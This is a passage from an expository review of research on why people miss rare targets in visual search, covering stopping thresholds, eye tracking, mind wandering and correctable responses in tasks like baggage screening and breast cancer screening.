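People don't follow the simplest stopping rule, which is to stop after looking at everything. According to *Mixing it up* (Wolfe, Hong and colleagues, 2025), this is true even when they search for a T among Ls, a task in which they probably do examine the letters one after another. In ordinary scenes, it is unclear what "everything" would mean, since nobody looking for a coffee mug at a picnic checks every leaf on a tree. Searchers must therefore use some other rule. If rare targets lead them to stop earlier, they will examine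 less of each display and miss more targets.

### A threshold that adjusts with experience

Marvin Chun and Jeremy Wolfe proposed a stopping rule in 1996. In their model, people first take in the whole display at once, and each item gets a level of activation. The level is higher if the item stands out or resembles the target. People then examine items one at a time, starting with the highest activation, and ignore any item below a cut-off called the activation threshold. If they find no target among the items above the cut-off, they answer "absent".

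Raising the activation threshold leaves fewer items to examine, which lowers the quitting threshold, so the searcher gives up sooner. Chun and Wolfe proposed that the quitting threshold falls a little after each correct "absent" answer and rises after each miss. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) explains that response times show a matching saw-tooth pattern. "Absent" answers speed up gradually over a run of correct ones and slow down sharply after a miss. When targets are rare, correct "absent" answers greatly outnumber misses, so the quitting threshold drifts down.

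A little algebra shows how far it should drift. Suppose each correct "absent" answer lowers the quitting threshold by a fixed step a, and each miss raises it by a fixed step b. If we ignore false alarms, the threshold settles where the two kinds of step cancel out:

(1 − p) · a = p · m · b

m = (a / b) · (1 − p) / p

Here p is the prevalence and m is the miss rate. At 50% prevalence the miss rate is a / b, so a searcher who reacts strongly to misses will miss few targets. At 6% prevalence the same searcher's miss rate should be nearly 16 times as high.

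*The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011) gives figures to compare with this. Fifteen novices searched simulated X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, in blocks of 300, and learned after each bag whether they had been right. The last row of the table gives the prediction from fixed steps, with a / b chosen to fit the result at 50% prevalence.

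| | 6% prevalence | 50% prevalence | 94% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to answer "absent" | 1.18 s | 1.51 s | 2.73 s |
| Miss rate | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| Miss rate predicted from fixed steps | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

The prediction is in the right direction but much too extreme. The threshold may not have settled within 300 bags, but it seems unlikely that these novices would eventually have missed nearly every weapon, so something must keep the threshold from falling that far.

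People may decide when to stop based on what they already know about searching. In *Efficient search termination without task experience*, Matan Mazor and Stephen Fleming asked people to look for a red dot, either among blue dots alone or among a mixture of blue dots and red squares. The first four displays contained no target, so people couldn't have learned when to stop from finding or missing one. They still gave up sooner when searching among blue dots alone, which was easier, and when there were fewer items.

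Wolfe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by mixing four search tasks of different difficulty at random. People neither spent too long on the easy tasks nor missed more targets in the hard ones, which suggests that they did not use one compromise threshold for all four. The slowdown after a miss was fairly consistent when people did one task at a time, but less clear when the tasks were mixed. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people begin with a reasonable idea of how long a search should take, based on a lifetime of searching, and that experience in the experiment only fine-tunes it. That would also explain why misses increase so much less than the fixed steps predict.

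Another problem with the 1996 rule is that it requires people to know when they have missed something. A baggage screener who overlooks a knife will usually never find out. But screeners do know when they find something and how long it took. In 2022 experiments that gave no feedback, Becker and colleagues tested whether people use this information.

Students searched 24 small, dim rings for one with a gap at the top. Every display started without one. On target trials, the computer waited two seconds in one block and four seconds in another, then turned the next ring the student looked at into a target. It made the change during an eye movement, so the students didn't notice. This let the researchers control how quickly people found targets without making the rings easier to see.

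When targets appeared after two seconds rather than four, students also gave up sooner on displays without a target. They gave up 0.65 seconds sooner in a group of 38 students at 50% prevalence, and 1.08 seconds sooner in another group of 37 at 80%. The second group looked at 77% of the rings before answering "absent" when targets appeared after two seconds, and 81% when they appeared after four. The first group showed a similar difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Finding targets quickly therefore seems to lower the quitting threshold. In a third experiment, the average delay stayed at three seconds, and varying how much the delay fluctuated had no detectable effect on when people gave up.

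People could plausibly set a quitting threshold this way without learning about their misses, but this doesn't explain the low-prevalence effect, because people don't find rare targets any faster than common ones. Students also didn't miss more targets in the two-second block, which isn't surprising, because the computer put each target directly in front of their eyes and they rarely gave up before it appeared. "Absent" answers took roughly nine to ten seconds in both groups. This is more puzzling, since a threshold that follows prevalence should have been higher at 80% than at 50%. Perhaps people adjust less to prevalence without feedback, but the comparison is between different students, so it is weak evidence.

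### Two thresholds instead of one

Stopping early is only half of the model Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010. In their account, a search proceeds as follows:

1. The searcher selects an item to examine.
2. Evidence about the item accumulates over a fraction of a second. If it reaches the criterion for a target, the searcher answers "present". If it reaches the opposite limit, the searcher dismisses the item.
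3. After dismissing an item, the searcher selects another one and evidence begins to accumulate again.
4. Meanwhile, a separate clock has been running since the display appeared. If it reaches the quitting threshold before the searcher has identified a target, the searcher answers "absent".

In this model, rarity raises the criterion in step 2, so the searcher needs more evidence to call an item a target. It also lowers the quitting threshold in step 4, so the searcher gives up sooner.

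When Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of simulated bags, people became much slower to give the rare "absent" answer but were no faster to answer "present". They also made more false alarms. These response times don't fit the simpler explanation that people rush whichever answer they give most often and become careless with it, which predicts faster "present" answers. The two-threshold model accounts for the asymmetry. People who expect a target still have to find something that looks like one before they can answer "present", but they can search longer before they answer "absent".

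In their other experiment, the share of bags with a target fell from 100% to zero over 500 trials and returned to 100% over the next 500. As targets grew rarer, people answered "absent" more quickly and their criterion became stricter. Both changes reversed as targets became common again, and both lagged somewhat behind the change in prevalence. The time people took to answer "present" did not change with prevalence, and neither did d′. Because the same people completed all the trials, differences between groups of volunteers can't explain the pattern.

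Average "present" times could stay roughly steady if rarity both lowers the quitting threshold and makes people demand more evidence before answering "present". The first change should shorten the average, because it cuts off searches that would have found a target late, and the second should lengthen it. The two effects need not cancel exactly. In the experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, people took longer to answer "present" at 6% prevalence than at 50% or 94%, which quitting sooner cannot explain on its own. Their d′ was about 3.6 at both 6% and 94% prevalence, while their criterion fell from 0.6 at 6% to −0.3 at 94%.

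In the same experiment, people answered "absent" only a third of a second faster at 6% prevalence than at 50%, but their miss rate for weapons was two and a half times as high. Some of the extra misses presumably came from the stricter criterion for each item, though response times cannot show how many.

### What the eyes reached

People who answer "absent" faster may have examined fewer items, or they may have examined just as many and dismissed each one more quickly. Peltier and Becker (2016) therefore used eye tracking to separate selection errors (targets never looked at) from identification errors (targets looked at but not recognised). A lower quitting threshold should produce more selection errors, while a stricter criterion should produce more identification errors.

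In their account of the earlier work, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) report in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* that 76% of the misses at 10% prevalence were selection errors, in which the searcher never looked at the target. The rest were identification errors, in which the searcher looked at the target but failed to report it. If searchers missed 40 of every 100 targets, for example, they would never look at about 30, and would look at the other 70 but fail to report about 10 of them. Perfect recognition would still leave a miss rate of about 30%. Looking at every target, with recognition no better than before, would reduce the miss rate to about 14%.

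However, the 76% figure describes all the misses at low prevalence, not just the additional ones that rarity causes. People fail to look at some targets even when targets are common. Selection errors can also happen when attention is drawn to the wrong items or wanders from the task, even if the searcher doesn't stop early.

Other measurements from the same experiment are better evidence that both thresholds moved. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer items before answering "absent", as a lower quitting threshold predicts. They also spent less time on each harmless item and more time on each target. Peltier and Becker explain this by supposing that evidence about each item starts closer to the limit for dismissing it. The searcher then needs less evidence to dismiss a harmless item and more to accept a target. Random variation in the evidence is also more likely to make the searcher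 dismiss a target.

People who search longer also do better when targets are rare. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, asked 141 students to find a T among 24 similar shapes at 10% prevalence. Each student's score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, correlated at 0.79 with the time the student took to answer "absent", so differences in search time could account for about 62% of the variation in scores. More motivated students may have both searched longer and looked more carefully at each shape, so the correlation does not show that making someone search longer would help as much. But we would expect such a correlation if the quitting threshold matters a great deal.

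### Searches that nobody can cut short

Sonar operators and guards monitoring surveillance video keep watching a changing scene and respond only when something appears, so they never have to answer "absent." If early quitting causes most of the misses, the low-prevalence effect should be much smaller in such tasks. Becker and colleagues tested this in 2024 with letters that drifted across a screen.

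In the first experiment, people looked for a T or an L among similar shapes. Some saw 240 still displays of 24 items for six seconds each, and pressed one key for "present" and another for "absent". Others watched a continuous 24-minute animation in which 24 items were always on the screen and each took about six seconds to cross it. They pressed a key only when they saw a target. A target appeared in either 40% or 10% of the six-second periods, and nobody received feedback. The analysis covered 193 online participants. The hit rates below are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

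| | 40% prevalence | 10% prevalence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still displays | about 54% | about 50% | about 4 points |
| Moving displays | about 43% | about 37% | about 6 points |

The effect was no smaller in the moving displays, where people had no trials to quit. In a second experiment, 115 people looked for both letters at once. One letter appeared in 40% of the periods and the other in 10%, so half of all periods contained a target. People found 41% of the common letters and 37% of the rare ones, again with no reliable difference between still and moving displays.

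*The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* also reports a low-prevalence effect in a task without separate trials. Participants watched grey disks that continually faded and returned, and responded when one stayed faint for too long. They missed a larger share of these events when the events were rarer.

Becker and colleagues argue that rarity raises the activation threshold in Chun and Wolfe's model. In a still display, people then examine fewer items and so quit sooner. In a moving display they can't quit, but they still ignore more of the items that pass. The positions of the targets found in the moving displays give this idea some support. Those targets were concentrated near the upper centre of the screen, as if people had kept their eyes on one region and waited for items to drift into it. With several items in that region at once, people would still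 have to choose which ones to examine.

The experiments are weaker evidence against the quitting threshold than they may seem. In the still condition, each display stayed on screen for six seconds whatever key people pressed, so an early "absent" answer saved no time. People did answer "absent" slightly sooner when targets were rare, after 3.9 seconds instead of 4.2, but they could keep looking afterwards. The prevalence effect was also unusually small. Raising prevalence from 10% to 40% increased the hit rate by about five percentage points, whereas in Peltier and Becker's work people found targets twice as often at 50% prevalence as at 10%. People gained nothing by quitting early in either condition, which may have removed much of the usual effect from both.

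The comparison between still and moving displays is also imprecise. The first experiment's results are compatible with an effect anywhere from about seven points larger in the still displays than in the moving ones to about ten points smaller. Since the average effect was only five points, the experiment cannot rule out that early quitting caused most of the effect in the still displays.

The researchers did not measure activation either. Wolfe and Van Wert's model already includes a stricter criterion for identifying each item, which could also produce misses in moving displays. Becker and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because people in the earlier eye-tracking work never looked at about three-quarters of the targets they missed. But those people searched still displays and could stop whenever they liked, so the proportion may be quite different when items move. The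 2024 experiments did not use eye tracking, so they could not check this, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have "quit" the moving displays by looking away from the screen.

The search for two letters is a more serious problem for the idea that early quitting alone explains the effect. A searcher who gives up early should miss more of both letters, but people missed more of the rare one. The same objection applies to Airport Scanner, where half of the bags contained something prohibited and players still missed most of the ultra-rare items. Rarity must therefore affect how people select or identify each kind of target.

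The results from moving displays therefore limit the two-threshold model but do not replace it. A low-prevalence effect can occur without early quitting, but there is still good evidence that early quitting adds to the effect when people can end a search themselves. They answer "absent" sooner and after looking at fewer items when targets are rare.

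## Attention that is drawn elsewhere or wanders

Rarity could affect each kind of target separately by changing what people look at. People look first at items that resemble the target, as in Chun and Wolfe's model, because they keep a description of the target in mind. Psychologists call this description a "target template" and its influence on where people look "guidance".

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes how guidance works with X-ray images of baggage. Standard scanners show metal objects in blue and most organic materials, including most explosives, in orange. A screener looking for a gun can therefore skip the orange regions and will usually find the gun sooner. With poor guidance, the screener looks at more harmless objects first and may never look at the gun.

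People guide their attention less well when they look for several things at once. In experiments by Stroud's group, people who knew the target's colour seldom looked at items in very different colours. When the target could have either of two very different colours, they looked at many items that had neither. With eight possible colours, they guided their attention even less well. Other experiments found that people looking for two colours tend to favour one at any given moment. They also rely less on colour when many items in the target's colour turn out to be harmless.

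These habits could make a rare type of target easier to miss. A screener who often finds water bottles and hardly ever finds a bomb may come to favour the bottle template over the bomb template. Suppose a display has 24 items, of which eight resemble the common target, eight resemble the rare one and eight resemble neither. Someone who checks the items in that order will reach a common target at the 4.5th item on average, and a rare one at the 12.5th. If they always stop after 12 items, they will look at every common target but only half of the rare ones. A single quitting threshold can therefore cause more misses of the rare type if guidance favours the common type.

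### One common target and one rare one

Godwin and colleagues (2015) tracked people's eyes to find out whether they overlook rare targets or look at them and reject them. Participants searched for the two T shapes described earlier, one of which was nine times as common as the other. The experiment was run twice and, according to *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, the two Ts had nearly the same colour in one version and very different colours in the other.

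People's eyes reached the rare T later than the common one, but only when the colours were very different. Guidance would produce this pattern, because a template for one colour also steers the eyes towards similar colours. People were also more likely to look at the rare T and reject it, and Godwin and colleagues concluded that rarity acted mainly through these identification errors. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, however, most misses were selection errors. Early stopping may explain much of the difference, since people have less reason to give up early when half of the displays contain a target.

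People also took longer to recognise rare targets once they had looked at them. However, people tend to look at each item for longer as a search goes on, so a target they reach late will get a longer look even if it is no harder to recognise. Godwin and colleagues therefore analysed short and long searches separately, but later described this as an approximate solution at best.

Adding items to a display is another way to test guidance, because extra items should interfere little if attention goes almost straight to the target. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* used this test with displays of constantly changing items. When people watched for two types of target, extra items interfered less with their search for the more frequent type. When the experimenters instead changed how often targets appeared overall, they found no such difference in guidance, although people still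 missed more of the rare targets and responded to them more slowly. Weaker guidance therefore seems to affect targets that are rarer than some other target, and is a less likely explanation for misses when a person is looking for only one thing.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that when people looked for more than two types of target, they found each type faster and missed it less often the more common it was. This resembles the steady rise in hit rates with target frequency in Airport Scanner, and it comes from a task in which the experimenters chose how often each target appeared.

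*No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* tested whether threats attract attention. If they do, rarity should harm the search for snakes less than the search for rabbits. The study found no sign that threatening targets received priority.

A target's location seems to matter more. When people search a scene, they use where objects usually belong as well as what they look like. *Object-scene relationships vary the magnitude of target prevalence effects in visual search* found a much smaller prevalence effect for targets in typical places than for targets in odd ones. Eye tracking showed that people looked disproportionately long at the most typical places. A rare object in an unexpected place is therefore especially easy to miss, which is a concern when someone has hidden it.

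### Streams of images

Putting a target in half of the displays makes early stopping less likely, but people could still stop before they get to the rare type, as the 24-item example shows. Michael Hout, Stephen Walenchok, Stephen Goldinger and Jeremy Wolfe removed that possibility in some of the four experiments in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015). They used both ordinary searches, during which they tracked people's eye movements, and two versions of a task in which people watched a rapid stream of images. One target was again common and the other rare.

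Hebert (2019), in *Exploring the Label Feedback Effect*, a dissertation from Goldinger's laboratory, explains the advantage of image streams, in which images appear one at a time in the centre of the screen and people answer "present" or "absent" only after the last one. Every image appears where people are already looking, so they don't have to decide where to look. They also don't have to decide when to stop.

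People still missed the rare targets more often in the streams. Early stopping and poor guidance of the eyes cannot explain this, and a habit of answering "absent" is an unlikely explanation when targets are present half of the time. The remaining explanations concern what happens after the target appears in front of someone, so Hout and colleagues attributed the misses to perception.

"Perception" is a broad term here. A person might fail to recognise the rare target, or might half-recognise it and want more evidence before accepting it, which is the stricter criterion for individual items in Wolfe and Van Wert's model. People also had to remember what they had seen until the stream ended, so a fleeting impression of a rare target could have faded before they answered. The streams show that rarity can cause misses without early stopping, but they do not distinguish between these possibilities.

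The ordinary searches support the same conclusion. According to Hebert, people in Hout's experiments missed rare targets about 12% to 34% of the time even when they looked directly at them. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) call these "looked but failed to see" errors and argue that the same mechanism makes people overlook typos and cyclists at intersections.

### Mind wandering

People can also look at a display while thinking about something else. Dewis and colleagues suspected that long runs of displays without a target bore people, and that boredom makes their minds wander, so they miss targets. They recruited 71 people in the UK to search for a T among Ls on their own computers, and analysed the results of 60. Each display contained 16 letters in assorted colours, and each person's T was always the same colour. Everyone completed 1,420 trials. The T appeared in 50% of them (710) for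 33 people and in 10% (142) for the other 27.

After a quarter of the trials, people answered a thought probe about whether they had just been thinking about the search task or something else. They were told that mind wandering was normal and asked to answer honestly. They received no feedback on their searches, because learning that they had missed a target might lead them to conclude that their minds had been wandering.

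The usual low-prevalence effect appeared. People were also less accurate on trials where they reported mind wandering, whether or not the display contained a T. When there was a T, mind wandering reduced accuracy more in the 10% group. That group also reported mind wandering more often.

Dewis and colleagues compared several statistical models to see how much of the prevalence effect mind wandering could explain. The table gives the results for accuracy on displays with a T. The Bayes factor is how many times more strongly the data support the top model than the model in that row. The predictive score estimates how well a model would predict new answers. Dewis and colleagues treated a difference in this score as reliable if it was more than twice its standard error.

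| Model | Bayes factor in favour of the top model | Predictive score relative to the top model (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Mind wandering affects accuracy, and prevalence affects neither | – | – |
| Prevalence affects accuracy only by changing mind wandering | 9.9 | −1.8 (1.0) |
| Prevalence changes mind wandering and also affects accuracy directly | 9.6 | −0.7 (1.9) |
| As above, and prevalence changes how much mind wandering harms accuracy | 8.1 | −0.3 (2.4) |
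| Mind wandering has no effect | more than 1,000 | below −90 |

Models without mind wandering did far worse than those that included it. Adding prevalence to a model that already included mind wandering usually improved it little or not at all. Dewis and colleagues found a similar pattern for false alarms and response times. They concluded that mind wandering explained most of the prevalence effect in most of their analyses, although they had expected it to explain only some of the effect.

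The experiment gives good evidence that people miss more targets when their minds wander, but much weaker evidence that mind wandering causes most of the low-prevalence effect. None of the first four models in the table predicted accuracy reliably better than the others. For false alarms and the time taken to answer "absent", even the Bayes factors barely separated the leading models, with some as low as 1.04. In the fullest model of accuracy on displays with a T, prevalence still had a clear direct effect, with a coefficient of 0.58 (interval 0.37 to 0.80), compared with −0.72 for mind wandering.

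The top model also cannot explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare, because prevalence changes neither accuracy nor the amount of mind wandering in that model. Dewis and colleagues recognise that, taken literally, the model implies that the prevalence effect does not exist in the form researchers have studied for two decades.

The design made it easier to leave prevalence out of the models than to leave out mind wandering. Every model included a baseline accuracy for each person, and each person searched at only one prevalence. Lower baselines in the 10% group could therefore account for much of the effect of rarity, even in a model without prevalence. Baselines could not replace mind wandering in the same way, because it varied from trial to trial within the same person. This matters most for the predictive scores, because the baselines already help to predict each person's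 answers.

Response times are also hard to explain if rarity works mainly by making minds wander. People took slightly longer to answer "absent" when their minds wandered, but they answered faster when targets were rare, as in most earlier experiments. The effect of prevalence on these times was also about five times as large as the effect of mind wandering (0.11 against 0.02 on the models' scale). Something else, such as a lower quitting threshold, must have made people faster. Mind wandering might still help explain why people are slow to recognise rare targets they have looked at, as Dewis and colleagues suggest.

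Finding a target may make people more confident that they were paying attention, which would affect their reports of mind wandering. The 10% group reported more mind wandering than the 50% group after displays with a T, but not clearly more after empty displays. People could not know in advance which displays contained a T, so boredom alone should have raised reports after both kinds of display. But the 10% group also found a smaller share of its Ts. If finding a T made people more confident that they had been paying attention, this group would report more mind wandering after displays with a T even if both groups' minds wandered equally often. Withholding feedback does not prevent this, because people know when they have found a T. The experiment did not test this explanation.

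Trials that combined a rare target with mind wandering were also scarce, which is why Dewis and colleagues used so many probes. Probes followed a quarter of the trials, but each person in the 10% group still answered only about 36 after displays with a T, or about 960 for the whole group. The 50% group answered nearly 5,900 after such displays.

The frequent probes may have reduced mind wandering, because a question every four trials or so interrupts a boring task and reminds people to concentrate. Dewis and colleagues therefore think they underestimated the contribution of mind wandering, and they suggest repeating the experiment with and without probes. They also excluded seven people who had spent more than a minute on a single trial, some of whom may have been the most distracted. But even if people's minds wandered more than the study measured, this would explain more of the prevalence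 effect only if it increased misses more at low prevalence than at high prevalence.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to harder searches. People often found the T even when their minds were wandering, but finding a weapon in a cluttered bag may be much harder in that state. *The Target Prevalence Effect is Mitigated by Less Resource Demanding Stimuli*, a conference abstract, reports fewer misses and a smaller prevalence effect with nature scenes than with urban scenes, probably because nature scenes demand less attention. Wandering attention might therefore harm performance more in a demanding search, although such a search might also hold people's attention better.

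When people search for a common target and a rare one in the same experiment, they miss more of the rare one. Mind wandering should make them miss both, so it does not readily explain the difference. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* also measured alertness, by asking people to detect flashes, and found no difference between sessions with frequent targets and sessions with rare ones, although people still missed more of the rare targets. That study used a different kind of search, and detecting a flash is not the same as thinking about the task, but the result does not fit an explanation based mainly on inattention.

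Dewis and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that rarity makes people's minds wander, which leads to errors, and that rarity also has some direct effect on performance. They do not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering because the margins between their models were small and there is much earlier evidence for other causes.

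## Targets noticed but answered wrongly

People can also notice a rare target and still answer "absent" out of habit. At 2% prevalence, "absent" is the right answer 98% of the time. The displays follow each other quickly, so a searcher can start to press "absent" before they have finished looking. If they then recognise a target, they have to stop that movement and press "present" instead, and sometimes they don't stop in time.

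These execution errors differ from ordinary slips of the finger. The computer model of simple visual search in *Covert-attention shifting superseded* includes "action slips", in which the model presses the opposite key with a fixed probability whatever the display contains. Such slips raise the miss rate and the false alarm rate by similar amounts. But in Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, the false alarm rate at 2% prevalence was only 0.06%, while the miss rate was 31%, so slips that went equally in both directions could explain almost none of the misses. If wrong keypresses cause the low-prevalence effect, nearly all of them must be towards "absent", which is what the habit would produce.

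### A key for taking back the last answer

Fleck and Mitroff tested this idea by letting people correct themselves. Ten of their 20 volunteers provided the figures used earlier to illustrate d′. The other ten did the same search, but if they realised that their last answer was wrong, they could press the Escape key during the next display to reverse it. Each display vanished as soon as they answered, so they could not look at it again. Someone who had never noticed the tool would have no reason to press Escape.

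Participants received no feedback on their answers or corrections. The researchers asked them to treat the task like airport security, keeping up the pace but missing nothing "dangerous". They also warned that tools would usually be rare and told participants to resist answering "absent" automatically.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate without the correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
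| Miss rate with the key, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Miss rate with the key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of misses corrected | 50% | 47% | 63% |

Before corrections, the two groups missed about the same share of tools, so having the correction key did not noticeably change how people searched. The improvement came from the corrections. At 2% prevalence, people corrected nearly two-thirds of their misses.

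Of all corrections, 94% reversed a miss, so people were not just guessing that they had missed something. At 2% prevalence, 98% of the displays were empty, and reversing answers at random would nearly always have turned a correct "absent" into a false alarm. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed the tools they had reported absent but answered too quickly, and that rarity may not be a general cause of high miss rates.

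Fleck and Mitroff also inferred from the response times of the group without the key that people had realised some of their mistakes. People answered 231 milliseconds faster on the displays leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. After a miss, they answered 161 milliseconds more slowly than they had just before it. In experiments with feedback, people might slow down because they have been told about the miss, but this group was given no feedback.

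The slowdown is weaker evidence that people knew they had missed a tool than the corrections are. If people tend to miss tools during unusually fast stretches, their next answers will be slower on average because they return to their normal speed, even if they have no idea they missed anything. Returning to normal speed would not lead them to press Escape after the displays where they had missed a tool.

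### How much of the effect the corrections removed

The miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% after corrections. Fleck and Mitroff treated this as no effect because the differences among the three prevalence levels were not statistically significant (p = .226), but the test included only ten people. The 95% confidence interval for the rise between 50% and 2% prevalence, calculated from the published statistics, is about −2 to +14 percentage points. The true effect could therefore have been zero, or two-thirds as large as the 21-point rise in the group without the key.

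Corrections made the effect smaller in this experiment. Before corrections, the miss rate in the group with the key was 19 points higher at 2% prevalence than at 50%, and corrections reduced that difference by 13 points. The rise in misses also differed significantly between the two groups (p = .015). Most of the effect in this task can reasonably be attributed to answers that people knew were wrong, but the experiment does not rule out other causes.

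Some wrong answers may also come from a stricter criterion for calling something a tool when tools are rare. In the group with the key, the false alarm rate fell from 0.80% at 50% prevalence to 0.03% at 2%, or from about eight in 1,000 empty displays to about three in 9,800. A strong habit of pressing "absent" might prevent some accidental "present" answers, but people could have taken those back too, and they hardly ever used the key for anything except misses. At least part of the fall may therefore come from a stricter criterion, but the evidence is weak because there were so few false alarms.

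It is also unclear what a correction shows. The person may have fully recognised the tool before pressing the wrong key out of habit. Or they may have decided to stop searching early, then recognised the tool a fraction of a second later from their memory of the display. Fleck and Mitroff left both possibilities open. In both cases the person recognises the tool in time to report it, but only the first is strictly an execution error.

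### Searches in which correction is not enough

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They used simulated X-ray images of baggage, with overlapping objects, instead of separate photographs. In three experiments, neither letting people correct their answers nor slowing them down removed the low-prevalence effect. In baggage experiments published in 2007, the effect had also persisted when people were forced to slow down, although Fleck and Mitroff suspected that those people had merely waited before starting to search.

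Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, cite two further studies, from 2010 and 2012, in which people searched for a T among Ls. As with baggage, the correction key reduced misses, but people still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Miyazaki describes the benefit of correction in difficult searches as marginal.

A correction key helps only when people have noticed the target they missed, which may be rare in a hard search. In the eye-tracking experiment by Peltier and Becker described earlier, searchers never looked at the target in 76% of their misses at 10% prevalence, so at most 24% of those misses could have been execution errors. In Fleck and Mitroff's easier search, people corrected 47% of their misses at the same prevalence.

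People can miss rare targets even when they don't have to search for them. Papesh and Goldinger asked volunteers to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that people missed 25% of mismatched pairs when these made up half of the trials, and nearly 50% when they made up 10%. There were only two faces to look at, so nobody could have overlooked one. The effect persisted when people could correct their answers, and when they could take a second look. Presumably, most people who missed a mismatch had judged the two faces to be the same person, rather than noticing the mismatch and pressing the wrong key.

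### Easy and hard searches compared

Anina Rich and colleagues had already compared an easy search with a hard one in *Why do we miss rare targets?* (2008). In the easy search, people looked for a horizontal line among vertical ones. The horizontal line stands out at once, however many vertical lines surround it. In the hard search, people looked for a T among Ls. They missed a larger share of targets in both searches when targets were rare, but apparently for different reasons.

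In the hard search, most misses at low prevalence happened because people gave up before their eyes reached the target, as Kunar and colleagues note in their summary of the eye-tracking results. Misses of the horizontal line are difficult to explain this way, because people hardly need to search for it. Rich and colleagues attributed those misses to wrong responses.

The researchers tested this by making people wait a minimum time before answering, which gives someone who has noticed the target time to stop the habitual keypress. The delay eliminated the low-prevalence effect in the search for a horizontal line, but not in the search for a T. People searching for a T could have used the extra time to examine more letters, but the delay did not require them to keep looking.

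In another experiment, Rich and colleagues removed the "absent" answer. Every display contained a target, and people pressed a key to report its orientation. People made more errors when an orientation was rare if there were two possible orientations and two keys, but this effect disappeared with four orientations and four keys. The errors in the two-key version look like the result of having one key that is nearly always right. They cannot have come from people deciding that the display was empty, since the target was always there.

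The four-key result has a second possible explanation. People generally take longer to choose among four answers than between two, and the extra time could have worked like the enforced pause. In both explanations, the errors come from choosing and making the response, not from failing to find the target.

These experiments explain most of the disagreement. Fleck and Mitroff's displays held between three and 18 separate objects, and people answered in under three seconds on average. A hammer among toys and fruit is harder to find than a horizontal line among vertical ones, but much easier than a weapon in a packed bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* takes a similar view of the research, attributing the extra misses to wrong keypresses when the target stands out or the search is simple with few items, but not in more difficult searches. The title of the 2007 paper, *Rare Targets Are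 Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, is therefore too general. Correction probably does remove most of the effect in the quick, fairly easy, two-key search that the paper describes.

Fleck and Mitroff suggested that, if rarity does not matter in correctable searches, researchers might safely show volunteers many more targets than they would meet in practice, which would save thousands of displays without targets. For hard searches, this would be misleading, because people would miss fewer targets in the laboratory than on the job. Their other recommendation, that experiments should prevent wrong keypresses or measure them separately, is sounder. Experiments that do neither may exaggerate the effect of rarity on jobs that do not involve rapid keypresses.

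### Jobs in which the answer is slow, confirmed or reversible

Execution errors should matter less when people have plenty of time to answer. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, while the volunteers in their study answered 1,400 times in about 80 minutes. A radiologist is unlikely to miss a tumour because of a habitual keypress. Fleck and Mitroff also cite an experiment that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. Slow answers alone would not guarantee that result, since a person can spend a minute on an image and still stop searching too soon.

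*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* shows that rarity can still shorten a slow search. Volunteers looked for a faint T hidden in visual noise. They clicked on the T or on the words "target absent", then had to confirm the answer and could return to the image to correct a mistake. They took an average of 13.5 seconds to answer "absent" when 4% of the images contained a T, and 22.8 seconds when extra images with a T raised the prevalence to 44%. They also received feedback on the extra images, which may have made them more careful, so prevalence may not account for the whole difference. But a habitual keypress is unlikely to explain why people searched for nine seconds less when targets were rare.

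Those volunteers changed 2.8% of their answers when asked to confirm them, and did so about equally often at both prevalences. Rarity could still have caused execution errors, because even a large effect could easily go undetected in this comparison. If rarity had made people answer wrongly on an extra 20% of the targets they noticed, that would have affected fewer than 1% of all answers at 4% prevalence.

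Confirming an "absent" answer could also become as automatic as giving it if people have to do it every time. A short enforced pause might work better for easy searches, given the results for the horizontal line, but nobody in these experiments compared it directly with confirmation.

Baggage screening is closer to the 2007 experiment in speed, since screeners spend about three to five seconds on each bag. Fleck and Mitroff recommended letting screeners rewind the conveyor belt or look again at individual images. They called the link between their task and the real job tenuous, because the images, responses and motivation all differ. Still, being able to retrieve the last bag seems useful wherever people work this fast, as long as its owner has not already taken it.

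The benefit of a correction key depends on how many of the missed targets the person noticed. Suppose screeners miss 30% of rare weapons. If they realise their mistakes as often as Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers did at 2% prevalence, correcting them would reduce the miss rate to about 11%. If they never looked at three-quarters of the missed weapons, as in the harder search for a T, correcting all the other misses would still leave a miss rate of about 23%.

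## How searchers learn that targets are rare

People who search less thoroughly because targets are rare must have some idea of how rare they are. They could get it from the instructions, from all the trials so far or from the last few. In an ordinary experiment these sources agree, so researchers have to make them disagree to find out which matters.

People can estimate accurately how common targets are without being told. In the baggage search by Ishibashi and colleagues, nobody told the volunteers how many bags would contain a weapon. After blocks at 6%, 50% and 94% prevalence, their average estimates were 7%, 55% and 92%.

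### The last ten trials and the last few dozen

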